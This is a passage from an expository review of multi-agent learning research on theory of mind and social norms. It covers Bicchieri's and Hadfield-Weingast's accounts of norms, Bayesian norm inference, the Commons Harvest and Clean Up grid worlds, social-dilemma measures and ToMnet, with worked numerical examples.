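# Theory of Mind and the Emergence of Social Norms in Multi-Agent Learning

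## Norms, conventions and theory of mind: the basic ideas

Multi-agent learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which several agents act in the same environment and each improves its behaviour through experience. Some researchers use these agents to study social norms, the informal rules about what members of a group may and may not do. They put agents into small simulated worlds and examine whether a newcomer can work out the rules of an existing group, or whether a group that starts without rules develops them. Much of this work relies on theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour.

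A newcomer to a village might see people walk past a neighbour's tree full of ripe apples without taking any, even though the tree is unfenced and unguarded. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulate almost exactly this situation. Their agents gain reward by eating apples, and visible markings show whose land is whose. The markings have no physical effect, so any agent can step onto a neighbour's land and eat. If the established agents hold back, they are following a rule, which a newcomer has to infer from their behaviour.

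The newcomer needs theory of mind to be puzzled. The term comes from research on chimpanzees. In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) describe it as the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions to oneself and others, and call it essential for predicting behaviour. It lets the newcomer see more than bodies moving along a path. They can expect a hungry person who likes apples to stop, and notice when that person doesn't. In the simulations, these terms have narrow technical meanings. A desire is usually a numerical reward the agent collects, and a belief is a probability.

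### Four reasons to walk past a tree

The villagers may have a habit of walking this path to work every morning, so it never occurs to them to stop. They may also have a taste for other foods and dislike apples. Or they may be following a convention, which is one of several workable ways of doing things that each member follows because the others do. For example, everyone might pick at the east end of the lane in the morning and the west end in the afternoon to keep their ladders out of each other's way, though the reverse order would work just as well. Finally, the village may have a social norm, a shared standard that sorts behaviour in a group into acceptable and unacceptable, under which taking a neighbour's apples is unacceptable. The entry on normativity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes norms from tastes because a norm sets a standard of correctness that does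 not depend on what anyone prefers at the moment.

On any given morning all four look the same. They come apart only when something changes.

| Why people walk past | Do they eat apples elsewhere? | If the others began to pick here | If one person picks here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habit | Yes | They keep walking | Surprise at most |
| Taste | No | They keep walking | Surprise at most |
| Convention | Yes | They switch too | The picker gets in the way, but nobody scolds |
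| Social norm | Yes | Many start picking | Others scold the picker, or worse |

The scolding in the last row is a sanction, an act by which one agent shows disapproval of another and which usually leaves the sanctioned agent worse off. Two well-known accounts of norms start from different columns of this table.

### Norms as expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her account on the third column, which covers what people would do if others behaved differently. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) gives the example of winter coats in Pittsburgh. Everyone there expects everyone else to wear one and would say that others expect the same of them, but these expectations don't affect anyone's choice. People wear coats because it is cold, whereas their choice to follow a social norm depends on such expectations.

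Under Bicchieri's definition, a rule R is a social norm in a population, for a type of situation in which people's interests partly conflict, if enough of the population knows that R exists and applies to that situation, and prefers to follow R on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough other people follow R. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that enough other people expect one to follow it. For some people the second condition has to include the possibility of sanctions, while others need only regard the expectation as legitimate. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes a norm as a triad of conditional preference, empirical expectations and normative expectations. A convention is a dyad because it lacks normative expectations. Bicchieri also points out that a normative expectation is a belief about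 other people's beliefs, so a full grasp of norms in her sense requires some theory of mind.

The normative part is there because norms often ask people to act against their own interest, as in a social dilemma, where each gains by not cooperating though all do better if all cooperate. Suppose two neighbours are each tempted to raid the other's trees. A purely selfish neighbour ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, like this:

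1. I pick and you refrain.
2. We both refrain.
3. We both pick.
4. I refrain and you pick.

Each neighbour then does better by picking, whatever the other does. Bicchieri argues that once a norm exists and the expectations behind it hold, each neighbour instead ranks both refraining first, then both picking, then picking alone, then refraining alone. Each now does best by matching the other, so the conflict has become a coordination problem. Conventions, by contrast, address situations that are coordination problems from the start. The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a stable solution to such a problem where at least one other stable solution was available, as with driving on the left or on the right.

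A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it, since the definition depends only on what people would prefer if their expectations were met. *The Rules We Live By* gives an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who studied the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that no one could offer help and claim a favour in return. An observer counting returned favours would find hardly any, yet a norm of reciprocity explains why the Ik made their repairs at night.

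Prohibitions raise a related difficulty because the forbidden act seldom happens while they are in force. *The Rules We Live By* states that no one can tell from the absence of an act alone whether a prohibition or something else is the cause. The observer has to find out what people believe and expect. On this view, evidence for a norm consists of people's answers to questions about their expectations, or behaviour that changes when those expectations change.

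### Norms as a classification with penalties

In *What is Law?*, Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and the political scientist Barry Weingast (2011) set out to explain legal order, but they state that their first axiom applies to any order based on social norms. The axiom is that people base their behaviour on a classification of acts as wrongful or not wrongful. In a legal order, an identifiable body chooses this classification deliberately, whereas in a spontaneous social order it grows out of people's dealings with one another. In both cases, ordinary members of the group can enforce it without police or judges.

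Their model shows why the group has to share the classification. A seller deals with two buyers who pay in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that the price is 12, delivery costs 7, and the seller cares about the next round as much as this one. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 7. If only that buyer stays away in the next round, the seller loses a profit of 5 and still gains by cheating. If both stay away, the seller loses 10, which is more than cheating saved. Deterring the seller therefore requires the buyer who wasn't cheated to join the boycott, and the two can act together only if they agree on which deliveries count as cheating.

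Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, restate this account with artificial agents in mind. They stress third-party punishment, in which people penalise an act through mockery, criticism or exclusion, for example, because the group classes it as wrong, whether or not it harmed them. They also explain how an observer can infer the group's classification when no court or council has announced it. An act is acceptable if people reliably choose it without being punished, and unacceptable if they reliably avoid it even though it would serve their interests, or are reliably punished for it. They acknowledge that one could also ask members of the group, and they credit Bicchieri with the point that norms may appear in shared beliefs when they don't appear in behaviour.

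In the apple tree example, Hadfield and Weingast would find strong evidence of a norm in two observations: the villagers like apples but leave these alone, and a passer-by objects when a child takes one. Bicchieri would still want to know whether the villagers would hold back if they thought everyone else had stopped doing so. An artificial agent that can watch people but not interview them has to rely mostly on observed behaviour. Bicchieri's warning about prohibitions still applies to such an agent, because avoidance is informative only if the observer has good reason to think that the act was tempting. Neither account requires a norm to do any good. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls norms with no discernible direct effect on welfare "silly rules".

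### The village as a Markov game

To put the village into a computer, researchers usually describe it as a Markov game, a formal model in which several agents act in a changing world and each receives its own rewards. At each step the world is in some state *s*: where everyone stands, which trees bear fruit. Every agent *i* chooses an action aᵢ, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on the old state and on what all *m* agents did:

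T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ)

A reward is the number that an agent receives for such a step. It represents what the agent wants, so that eating an apple might bring 1 and walking might cost a little:

Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′)

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, in general a probability for each action:

πᵢ(aᵢ | s)

Reinforcement learning is the improvement of a policy by trial and error. The learner tries actions, sees what reward follows, and shifts towards the policy with the highest expected total, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

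maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, contrasts reinforcement learning with classical game theory, which looks for the policies that experienced players would settle on. Reinforcement learning models how inexperienced players move towards those policies, so it is useful for studying how norms arise.

Nothing so far mentions norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add them as functions that take an agent's history *h*, its past actions and the states in which it took them, and return 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. This is close to Hadfield and Weingast's classification in another notation. A learner can then hold a degree of belief in each possible set of norms *N* and revise it by Bayes' rule:

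P(N | h) ∝ P(h | N) × P(N)

In words, the belief in *N* after seeing *h* is proportional to the belief in *N* before seeing it, multiplied by the probability of *h* if *N* were in force.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the newcomer starts out giving a 10% chance to a norm against picking on other people's land. She thinks a villager who likes apples would walk past the tree 20% of the time without the norm and 95% of the time with it. Her belief in the norm rises to about 35% after one villager walks past, 71% after a second and 92% after a third. If she instead thinks the villagers dislike apples and would walk past 95% of the time with or without the norm, the same three observations leave her belief at 10%. How much she learns from the observations therefore depends on her estimate of what people would do without a norm, and that estimate comes from theory of mind.

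### Learning with and without a model

A model-free learner adjusts its behaviour in response to reward, without modelling how the world works. If it takes a neighbour's apple and a bystander penalises it, the value it stores for that action in that situation drops a little. After enough repetitions, it stops taking the apples. It doesn't need to represent the rule or the bystander's reason for enforcing it.

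A model-based learner has an estimate of T, the way actions change the world, and plans with it. It values an action by averaging over the states that might come next, adding the immediate reward to the discounted value V of wherever it ends up:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

If an agent's model also covers other agents' wants and the rules they might be following, it can learn a norm by watching them, before anyone has punished it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their model-based agents need orders of magnitude less experience than model-free agents that learn norms from sanctions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model-based agents start with a reasonably accurate model of the environment and a defined space of candidate norms, and the model-free agents have neither. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect capable systems to combine the two kinds of learning.

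### One norm, many learners

Both kinds of learner face the central puzzle of the subject, which is how members of a group come to share a norm instead of each learning a different version. Each member has to learn the norm alone from what they have seen, and no two have seen quite the same things. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this a paradoxical aspect of social life, because norms act as shared constraints even though people learn and sustain them without central direction.

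They propose that each agent starts by assuming that a common set of norms exists and that nearly everyone complies with it nearly all the time, without knowing what those norms are. This assumption lets the newcomer treat her three villagers as three observations of one rule, where a more cautious observer might see three people with scruples of their own. If all the agents in a group make the assumption, their beliefs can converge and their behaviour can follow, so an assumption that was false at first may become true.

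It can also mislead the newcomer, who may infer a rule when the three people are acting that way only because they have just eaten. The agents in this model assume that the others are already certain of the norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan concede that this may be inaccurate, since the others may still be learning too. They make the assumption anyway because working out what every other agent believes about the norms is far harder.

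The newcomer first has to work out what the villagers want, perhaps from the apples they eat at home. She then notices that this does not explain why they walk past this tree. She raises her belief in the norms that would explain it, and lowers it again if she sees people picking freely. If her belief is strong enough, she leaves the apples where they are, either because she would mind breaking the rule or because she does not want to be scolded. Anyone who arrives later and sees her walk past the tree has more evidence of a norm.

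## The simulated worlds: harvesting a shared resource and cleaning a shared river

Most of these experiments take place in two small grid worlds or variations on them. In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back only while other apples remain nearby. In Clean Up, apples grow only while a river is clean, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Neither world has built-in norms, but each has a problem that a norm could solve.

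Both worlds belong to Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test worlds from Google DeepMind. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, designed it to test how trained agents behave with unfamiliar agents. They call the physical part of a world, including its map and rules of growth, the substrate. A test scenario combines a substrate with background agents, who act as the established members of the group. The second release has 50 worlds and more than 256 scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023). Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt nine such worlds, including these two, to run on graphics processors. This makes training faster, which matters because reinforcement learners need so much experience. A billion steps of a simple two-player world take under three hours in SocialJax and about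 150 hours in one common Melting Pot set-up.

### What an agent sees and does

In nearly all the worlds of *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), an agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares that extends nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side. It can step forwards, backwards or sideways, and turn left or right. Agents in Melting Pot receive this view as an image, while those in SocialJax receive a grid of numbers that stand for apples, walls, water and other agents. With either kind of input, an agent picking apples may not know whether anyone is cleaning the river.

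Agents can also fire a beam at whoever is in front of them, and its effect varies between versions. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps but has no direct effect on anyone's reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), the beam is a fine. It subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it, while an apple is worth 1. Agents can use the beam to punish wrongdoers, but they can also use it to get rid of a rival that has done nothing wrong.

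### Commons Harvest: one patch, eaten slowly or fast

An empty square in Commons Harvest regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples hang close by. Hughes and colleagues count the apples within two squares, measured along rows and columns, and use these probabilities per step:

- no apples nearby: 0
- one apple: 0.005
- two apples: 0.02
- three or more: 0.05

For a worked example, take an isolated patch of five trees in the shape of a plus sign, so that every tree is within two squares of every other. A single agent decides how many apples it will always leave standing and eats anything above that number as soon as it appears. Ignoring the time it spends walking, the rule above gives these yields:

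| Apples left standing | Empty squares | Chance that each regrows, per step | Expected new apples in 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.02 | 60 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.005 | 20 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that strips the patch gets five apples in under ten steps and then nothing until the game resets. If it leaves three apples unpicked, it gets about a hundred. A lone agent therefore has good reason to hold back, and Perolat and colleagues found that a lone learner did learn to harvest sustainably. But if a second agent is going to strip the patch anyway, it will take the three apples that the first agent spared.

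SocialJax has three maps for this game. On the open map, any agent can reach any patch. The closed map puts the apples in two rooms, each with one entrance that a single agent can defend with its beam. On the partnership map, each room has two entrances, so defending a room takes two agents.

### Clean Up: somebody has to leave the orchard

In Clean Up, the apples and the river are in different parts of the map. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, a new square of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step, until waste covers 40% of the river. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up, reaching zero at 40% coverage. Their appendix gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125x, where x is the "saturation" of the river. Here x presumably measures how far the river is from being saturated, since otherwise apples would grow fastest when the river is dirtiest.

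Each round starts with too much waste in the river for any apples to grow. Agents remove waste with a second beam, and once the river is below saturation, they have to clear about one square every two steps to keep it from getting worse. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples that grow as a result go to whichever agent reaches them first, while the cleaner has to come from the far end of the map.

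### Social dilemmas and how to draw them

Both worlds are social dilemmas, in a sense that Hughes and colleagues make precise. Suppose that each of *N* agents follows either a cooperating or a defecting policy. Write C(x) for the average return of a cooperator when *x* of the other agents cooperate, and D(x) for that of a defector in the same company. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

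1. C(N − 1) > D(0). Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0). A cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
3. D(x) > C(x) when *x* is small, which they call fear, or when *x* is large, which they call greed, or both.

The two neighbours tempted to raid each other's trees fit this definition. If we score their four outcomes from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, then C(1) = 3, D(0) = 2 and C(0) = 1, so the first two conditions hold. Fear is present because D(0) is greater than C(0), and greed because D(1) = 4 is greater than C(1). But the neighbours make only one choice each, while in a *sequential* dilemma cooperation is a policy that an agent has to learn and carry out over hundreds of steps.

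A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the payoffs for cooperating (C) and defecting (D) as two lines against the number of other agents who cooperate. Wherever the D line is higher, an agent gains by defecting. Fear appears as a gap between the lines at the left of the diagram, where few others cooperate, and greed as a gap at the right, where most do.

To draw a Schelling diagram, researchers need examples of cooperators and defectors, but these worlds are too complicated for anyone to write down the ideal policy for either. Hughes and colleagues altered the worlds instead. In Harvest they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking where apples were sparse, and in Clean Up they created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean. Guo, Shi and colleagues trained cooperators on the group's total reward and defectors on their individual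 rewards. They found fear in all three Harvest maps. On the open map, a single defector did severe damage because it took the last apple of each patch. They found greed in Clean Up. Apples grew only when at least three agents cleaned, and once enough agents were cleaning, an additional agent earned more by staying in the orchard.

The result depends partly on which agents count as cooperators. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built variants of both worlds for agents controlled by a large language model. For their diagrams, they told some agents to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. Clean Up again showed only greed, but in Harvest an agent did better by defecting however many others cooperated, so both fear and greed were present. The variants' growth rules also differ from those in SocialJax, so the agents may not explain the whole difference.

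Economists would call Harvest a common-resource problem and Clean Up a public-good problem. In Harvest, agents are tempted to take too much of a shared resource. In Clean Up, someone has to do work that benefits everyone, and agents are tempted to free-ride by leaving it to others. Harvest needs a prohibition, which forbids bringing about a certain state, such as an empty patch. Clean Up needs an obligation, which requires an agent to achieve something within a set time once a condition holds, such as cleaning within 20 steps once the river is too dirty. A few willing cleaners can keep everyone fed, but one agent that overharvests can ruin an orchard for the rest. Cleaning is also easier to observe than restraint, because an agent that holds back from harvesting looks much like one that is walking past.

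### Measuring how a group does

Total reward is the obvious measure of success, but it can hide a lot. Perolat and colleagues therefore track four quantities. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In a game of 1,000 steps it is about 500 if the harvest is steady, and about 50 if the group eats everything in the first 100 steps. Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out a penalty. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

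E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the total reward of agent *i*. E is 1 if five agents collect ten apples each, and 0.2 if one of them collects all fifty.

For Clean Up, researchers also count the squares of waste that agents clear. Guo, Fang and colleagues add an effective number of cleaners, 1 / Σᵢ sᵢ², where sᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. The value is 5 when five agents contribute equally, and about 2.2 when three agents do 60%, 30% and 10% of the work. A falling value could mean that agents are free-riding or that they have sensibly divided the labour, so the researchers check it against the total amount cleaned.

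None of these measures is reliable on its own. Guo, Shi and colleagues score Harvest by the apples left on the map, and they point out that the score also stays high when very altruistic agents hardly eat. Reward can also mislead, as in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026), where training small language models on Harvest helped the patches survive much better but left the reward curve nearly flat.

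### What selfish learners did

In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, each agent learned independently and was rewarded only for the apples it collected. In the first of three phases, which lasted about 900 games, the agents wandered about, ate the apples they came across and left plenty behind. In the second, they became good at harvesting and stripped the orchard. At the worst point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had acted at random, and no apples were left by about step 500 of a game.

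After roughly 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. This happened because the agents had learned to shoot one another, not because they had learned restraint. When apples were scarce, knocking out a rival left more for the shooter, and agents gradually began to do this when apples were plentiful too. With so many agents out of play at any moment, the orchard could recover. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

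This looks more like the beginnings of private property than the enforcement of a norm, since the agents fired at competitors whether or not those competitors had over-harvested. In one experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It kept the others out of a small territory and harvested sustainably there, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. On maps with walled regions, where every agent could fire, rewards became more unequal the easier a region was to defend. The agents' solution was also a poor one. The Schelling diagram for firing shows that, late in training, each agent got more reward by firing whatever the others did, but the group as a whole did best when seven of its members did not fire.

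Hughes and colleagues found that groups of five ordinary selfish learners failed in both Harvest and Clean Up. They then gave agents a dislike of inequality, using a formula from behavioural economics:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The first sum represents a kind of envy, which grows as others get ahead, and the second a kind of guilt about being ahead. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If an envious agent has collected two apples and each of the other four has collected four, it subtracts 5/4 × 8 = 10 from its reward and ends up at −8. A guilty agent that has four apples when each of the others has two subtracts only 0.1. Since agents rarely eat at the same moment, each compares running totals in which older apples gradually count for less.

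Guilt helped in Clean Up, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents settled into regular cleaning and the group's total reward was high. Envy helped in Harvest, where even one envious agent among five could fine the others into harvesting sustainably, although the group lost a huge amount of reward to the fines. Envy did not help in Clean Up because, as Hughes and colleagues explain, a fine discourages grabbing at the moment it happens but does not make cleaning more attractive. Timing seems to be essential, because the benefit disappeared when they delayed the feelings of guilt or envy. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt helped only when nearly every agent in the group felt it.

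Selfish learners still fail in these worlds. On the open Harvest map, Guo, Shi and colleagues report a mean return of 67 for agents that learn from their own reward, against 420 for agents that share a common reward. In Clean Up, the selfish agents got 0 and the common-reward agents got 970. Agents that valued another's apple half as much as their own did best there, with 1,780. One likely reason a fully shared reward did worse is that an agent can hardly tell whether its own actions helped, and it receives reward even when it does nothing.

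All these remedies change what the agents want. None of the agents had to work out that the group had a rule.

### A world with land, jobs and wages

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's village combines Harvest, Clean Up and a third Melting Pot world called Territory. Apples grow faster near other apples, and all growth slows as the river gets dirtier. An agent gains a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 0.01 for each action. A field stripped of apples turns sandy but, unlike a patch in the standard game, has a slight chance of recovering. The agents can see everything that happens, which makes learning from others much easier than with an 11-by-11 window.

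Besides the markings on the land, each agent has one of three appearances, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call cleaner, farmer and egalitarian. An appearance gives an agent no special abilities, but a norm can refer to it. Agents can also hand over apples as payment. Together these features make four kinds of useful norm possible:

- property, such as not picking apples on someone else's land
- restraint, such as not picking an apple with fewer than three others around it
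- division of labour, such as requiring cleaners to clean once more than 30% of the river is dirty
- payment, such as requiring farmers to pay someone if they have not done so for a certain number of steps

The researchers combined such conditions with different thresholds to generate a list of 68 possible norms, 31 of them prohibitions and 37 obligations. Some are pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing north. The last norm on the list requires agents to sanction anyone who breaks a norm, although the experiments involve no sanctions. The Bayesian norm learner has to identify which of the 68 norms a group follows.

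### Worlds with hidden rules

The standard worlds have fixed rules of growth, so an agent can master them through long practice. Guo, Fang and colleagues created OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, released in October 2026, to study how agents cope when they have to discover the rules while dealing with one another. Each episode has a new map and new hidden rules, under which five agents play five trials of at most 400 steps each. An OpenHarvest trial ends early if no apples are left. The world resets between trials, but each agent keeps a record of what it has found out and a short list of lessons it has written for itself.

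In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Agents have to turn dark waste into medium and then light before they can clear it. They make cleaning tools by picking up two of four basic tools in a particular order, which gives 16 possible pairs. Only seven pairs work, of which five clear light waste of one colour each, one lightens dark waste and one lightens medium waste. The game assigns these seven effects to pairs at random, so there are 16 × 15 × … × 10 = 57,657,600 possible sets of rules.

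OpenHarvest has apples in five colours, and each apple goes from unripe to ripe to overripe. For each colour, hidden rules rank these three stages by reward and by how fast the tree regrows after the apple is eaten. Each ranking has six possible orders, so the ten rankings allow 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 sets of rules. The most valuable stage may also be the one after which the tree regrows most slowly. Apples that nobody eats eventually rot, and their trees regrow after a fixed delay, no matter how few apples are left in the patch. The beam sends an agent back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps.

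These hidden rules are physical, but they still make norms harder to recognise. A newcomer who sees the others leave the green apples alone can't tell whether they are showing restraint or know that green apples give little reward at this stage. Discovering the rules did not solve the social problem, since every team of language models eventually used up its orchard.

### What the worlds leave out

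Perolat and colleagues note that people managing a real fishery or pasture can bargain, build consensus, appeal to local officials and think about one another's thoughts, while their agents cannot. They suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough. Their own agents did restore the harvest that way, but by constantly knocking one another out of the game. OpenSocialJax has agents that can reason in words about what the others are up to, but they can't speak to each other. Guo, Fang and colleagues name communication and better theory of mind as the next things to add.

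The designers also decide what every agent is rewarded for. An observer who knows that apples are the only source of reward can spot restraint much more easily than someone watching real villagers, who may dislike apples or be saving them for a feast. The beam comes with no explanation, so an agent that loses 50 points after taking an apple has to infer whether it broke a rule or was just in another agent's way.

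## Inferring what another agent wants

An agent that does not know what the others are rewarded for has to infer their goals from their actions. It can calculate the goals from a model of rational choice, train a neural network on many examples of behaviour, or ask a language model for explanations and then test them.

### Inverse planning

Planning starts with a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning runs the other way, inferring an agent's goal by asking which goal would make its actions sensible. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it as a theory of how people understand one another in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). The observer takes four steps:

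1. List the goals that the other agent might have, and give each a starting probability.
2. For each goal, plan as if pursuing it. This gives a value Q(s, a) for every action in the current situation.
3. Convert these values into the probability that someone with this goal would take the action observed.
4. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of goals that made the action likely and lower that of the others.

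To turn values into probabilities, the observer has to assume something about how reliably the agent picks good actions. The usual assumption is a Boltzmann policy, a model of noisy choice in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Here *g* is the goal and Q is the value of the action to someone who has that goal. Dividing by the sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β expresses how rational the observer takes the agent to be. If β is 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and watching teaches the observer nothing. If β is very large, the agent almost always takes a best action. After several actions, the observer multiplies their probabilities together:

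P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Suppose a villager leaves home and the newcomer wants to know which of two apple patches he is heading for. One is four squares north, and the other is three squares north and three east. She thinks he is equally likely to be heading for either patch and that their apples are equally good. Each step has a reward of −1, so the value of an action is minus the length of the trip that begins with it. The villager steps north, then east.

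The trip to the north patch takes four steps if he starts by going north and six if he starts in any other direction. The trip to the north-east patch takes six steps if he starts north or east and eight if he starts south or west. With β = 1, the probability of a step north is 1/(1 + 3e⁻²) = 0.71 if he wants the north patch and 1/(2 + 2e⁻²) = 0.44 if he wants the north-east one. After he steps north, her belief that he wants the north-east patch falls from 50% to 38%, because someone going there could just as well have started by walking east.

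The step east takes him away from the north patch. Its probability is 0.10 if he is going there and still 0.44 if he is going north-east, so her belief in the north-east patch rises to 74%. Other values of β lead to quite different conclusions from the same two steps:

| Assumed β | Belief in the north-east patch after the step north | After the step east |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 52% |
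| 1 | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 33% | 99% |

Assuming too much rationality can make an observer confident in the wrong goal. If the villager wants the north patch but behaves as if β were 1, he will make that stray step east about one time in ten. When he does, an observer who assumes β = 3 will be 99% sure of the wrong patch. The value of β also depends on the units of Q, since doubling every Q-value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

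### Adding beliefs

Baker and colleagues later extended the method to infer beliefs and desires together, which they called Bayesian theory of mind. In their best-known experiment, a hungry student walks past one food truck, looks behind a building where another truck might be parked, and comes back to the first. People who watch this conclude that the student was hoping for a different truck and did not know whether it was there. To explain the detour, an observer has to consider what the student could see as well as what the student wanted. The model's inferences are similar to those people make.

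*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) states the two assumptions behind this kind of inference, that people's beliefs fit what they have observed and that they act efficiently to get what they want. An observer can ignore the other agent's beliefs when that agent sees everything, as in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's village. This shortcut fails in Clean Up, where an agent that stays in the orchard may be unwilling to clean, or may not know that the river is dirty because it cannot see the river from there.

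Inferring beliefs as well as goals makes the calculation much larger. With five possible goals and twenty possible beliefs, the observer needs a plan for each of a hundred combinations.

### ToMnet: learning to model others from examples

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, wanted to avoid both this cost and the need to write down assumptions about rationality by hand. They trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict agents after watching them briefly. It combines three smaller networks:

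- The character net turns each recording of an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The result captures lasting traits, such as which object the agent prefers.
- The mental-state net does something similar with what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction net takes both results and the current state of the world. It predicts the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking and the squares it is likely to visit.

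During training, ToMnet repeatedly receives recordings of an agent and has to predict what that agent will do in a new maze. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the prediction errors. Since the agents vary, ToMnet has to learn both what agents generally do and how to identify one agent's peculiarities from little evidence. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the first to a Bayesian prior and the second to a posterior. In their simplest test, with agents that moved at random but favoured some directions, ToMnet's predictions came close to the exact Bayesian answer.

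The researchers then trained ToMnet on 120 reinforcement learners of three kinds and tested it on 120 new ones. Some agents were blind, some could see a window of 5 by 5 squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred each agent's kind from its past behaviour. It also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not noticed, one that explored by following the wall on its left and one that followed the wall on its right.

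#### The false-belief test

Psychologists often test theory of mind with the Sally-Anne test. A child watches Sally put an object away and leave, then sees someone else move it. To say where Sally will look for it, the child has to separate Sally's belief from the facts.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a maze version of the false-belief test. An agent sees its favourite object, a blue square, but has to visit another location before collecting it. When the agent gets there, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent becomes much less likely to turn back towards the old position if it can see the swap, but turns back as before if it can't. ToMnet predicted this difference, even though its input was the whole maze, including swaps the agent couldn't see. Its predictions changed gradually with the swap's distance from the agent, whereas the agent's view had a sharp edge. A version of ToMnet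 trained without swaps showed the same pattern.

The test does not settle whether ToMnet represents beliefs. A network that had learned only that agents return to where they last saw an object would make the same predictions. In another experiment, the researchers trained ToMnet to predict what agents believed about each object's position, and it learned that agents with narrower fields of view are more often mistaken. This training required the agents' own reports of their beliefs, however, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method would scale, because a real observer gets few such reports.

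In these experiments, ToMnet observes one agent at a time and never acts. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar network to help an agent cooperate with unfamiliar partners in a cooking game. The network estimates the probability of each intention, such as picking up an onion, on a fixed list. The researchers train it with correct labels from the game.

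### Rewarding influence over others

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) give each agent playing Clean Up and Harvest a second network that learns to predict everyone's next action from their previous actions and the agent's own view. The agent uses this network to estimate what a neighbour would have done if the agent itself had acted differently, and it earns extra reward when its actual choice influenced the neighbour's action.

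For agent *k*, the extra reward is a sum over the other agents *j*:

cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ]

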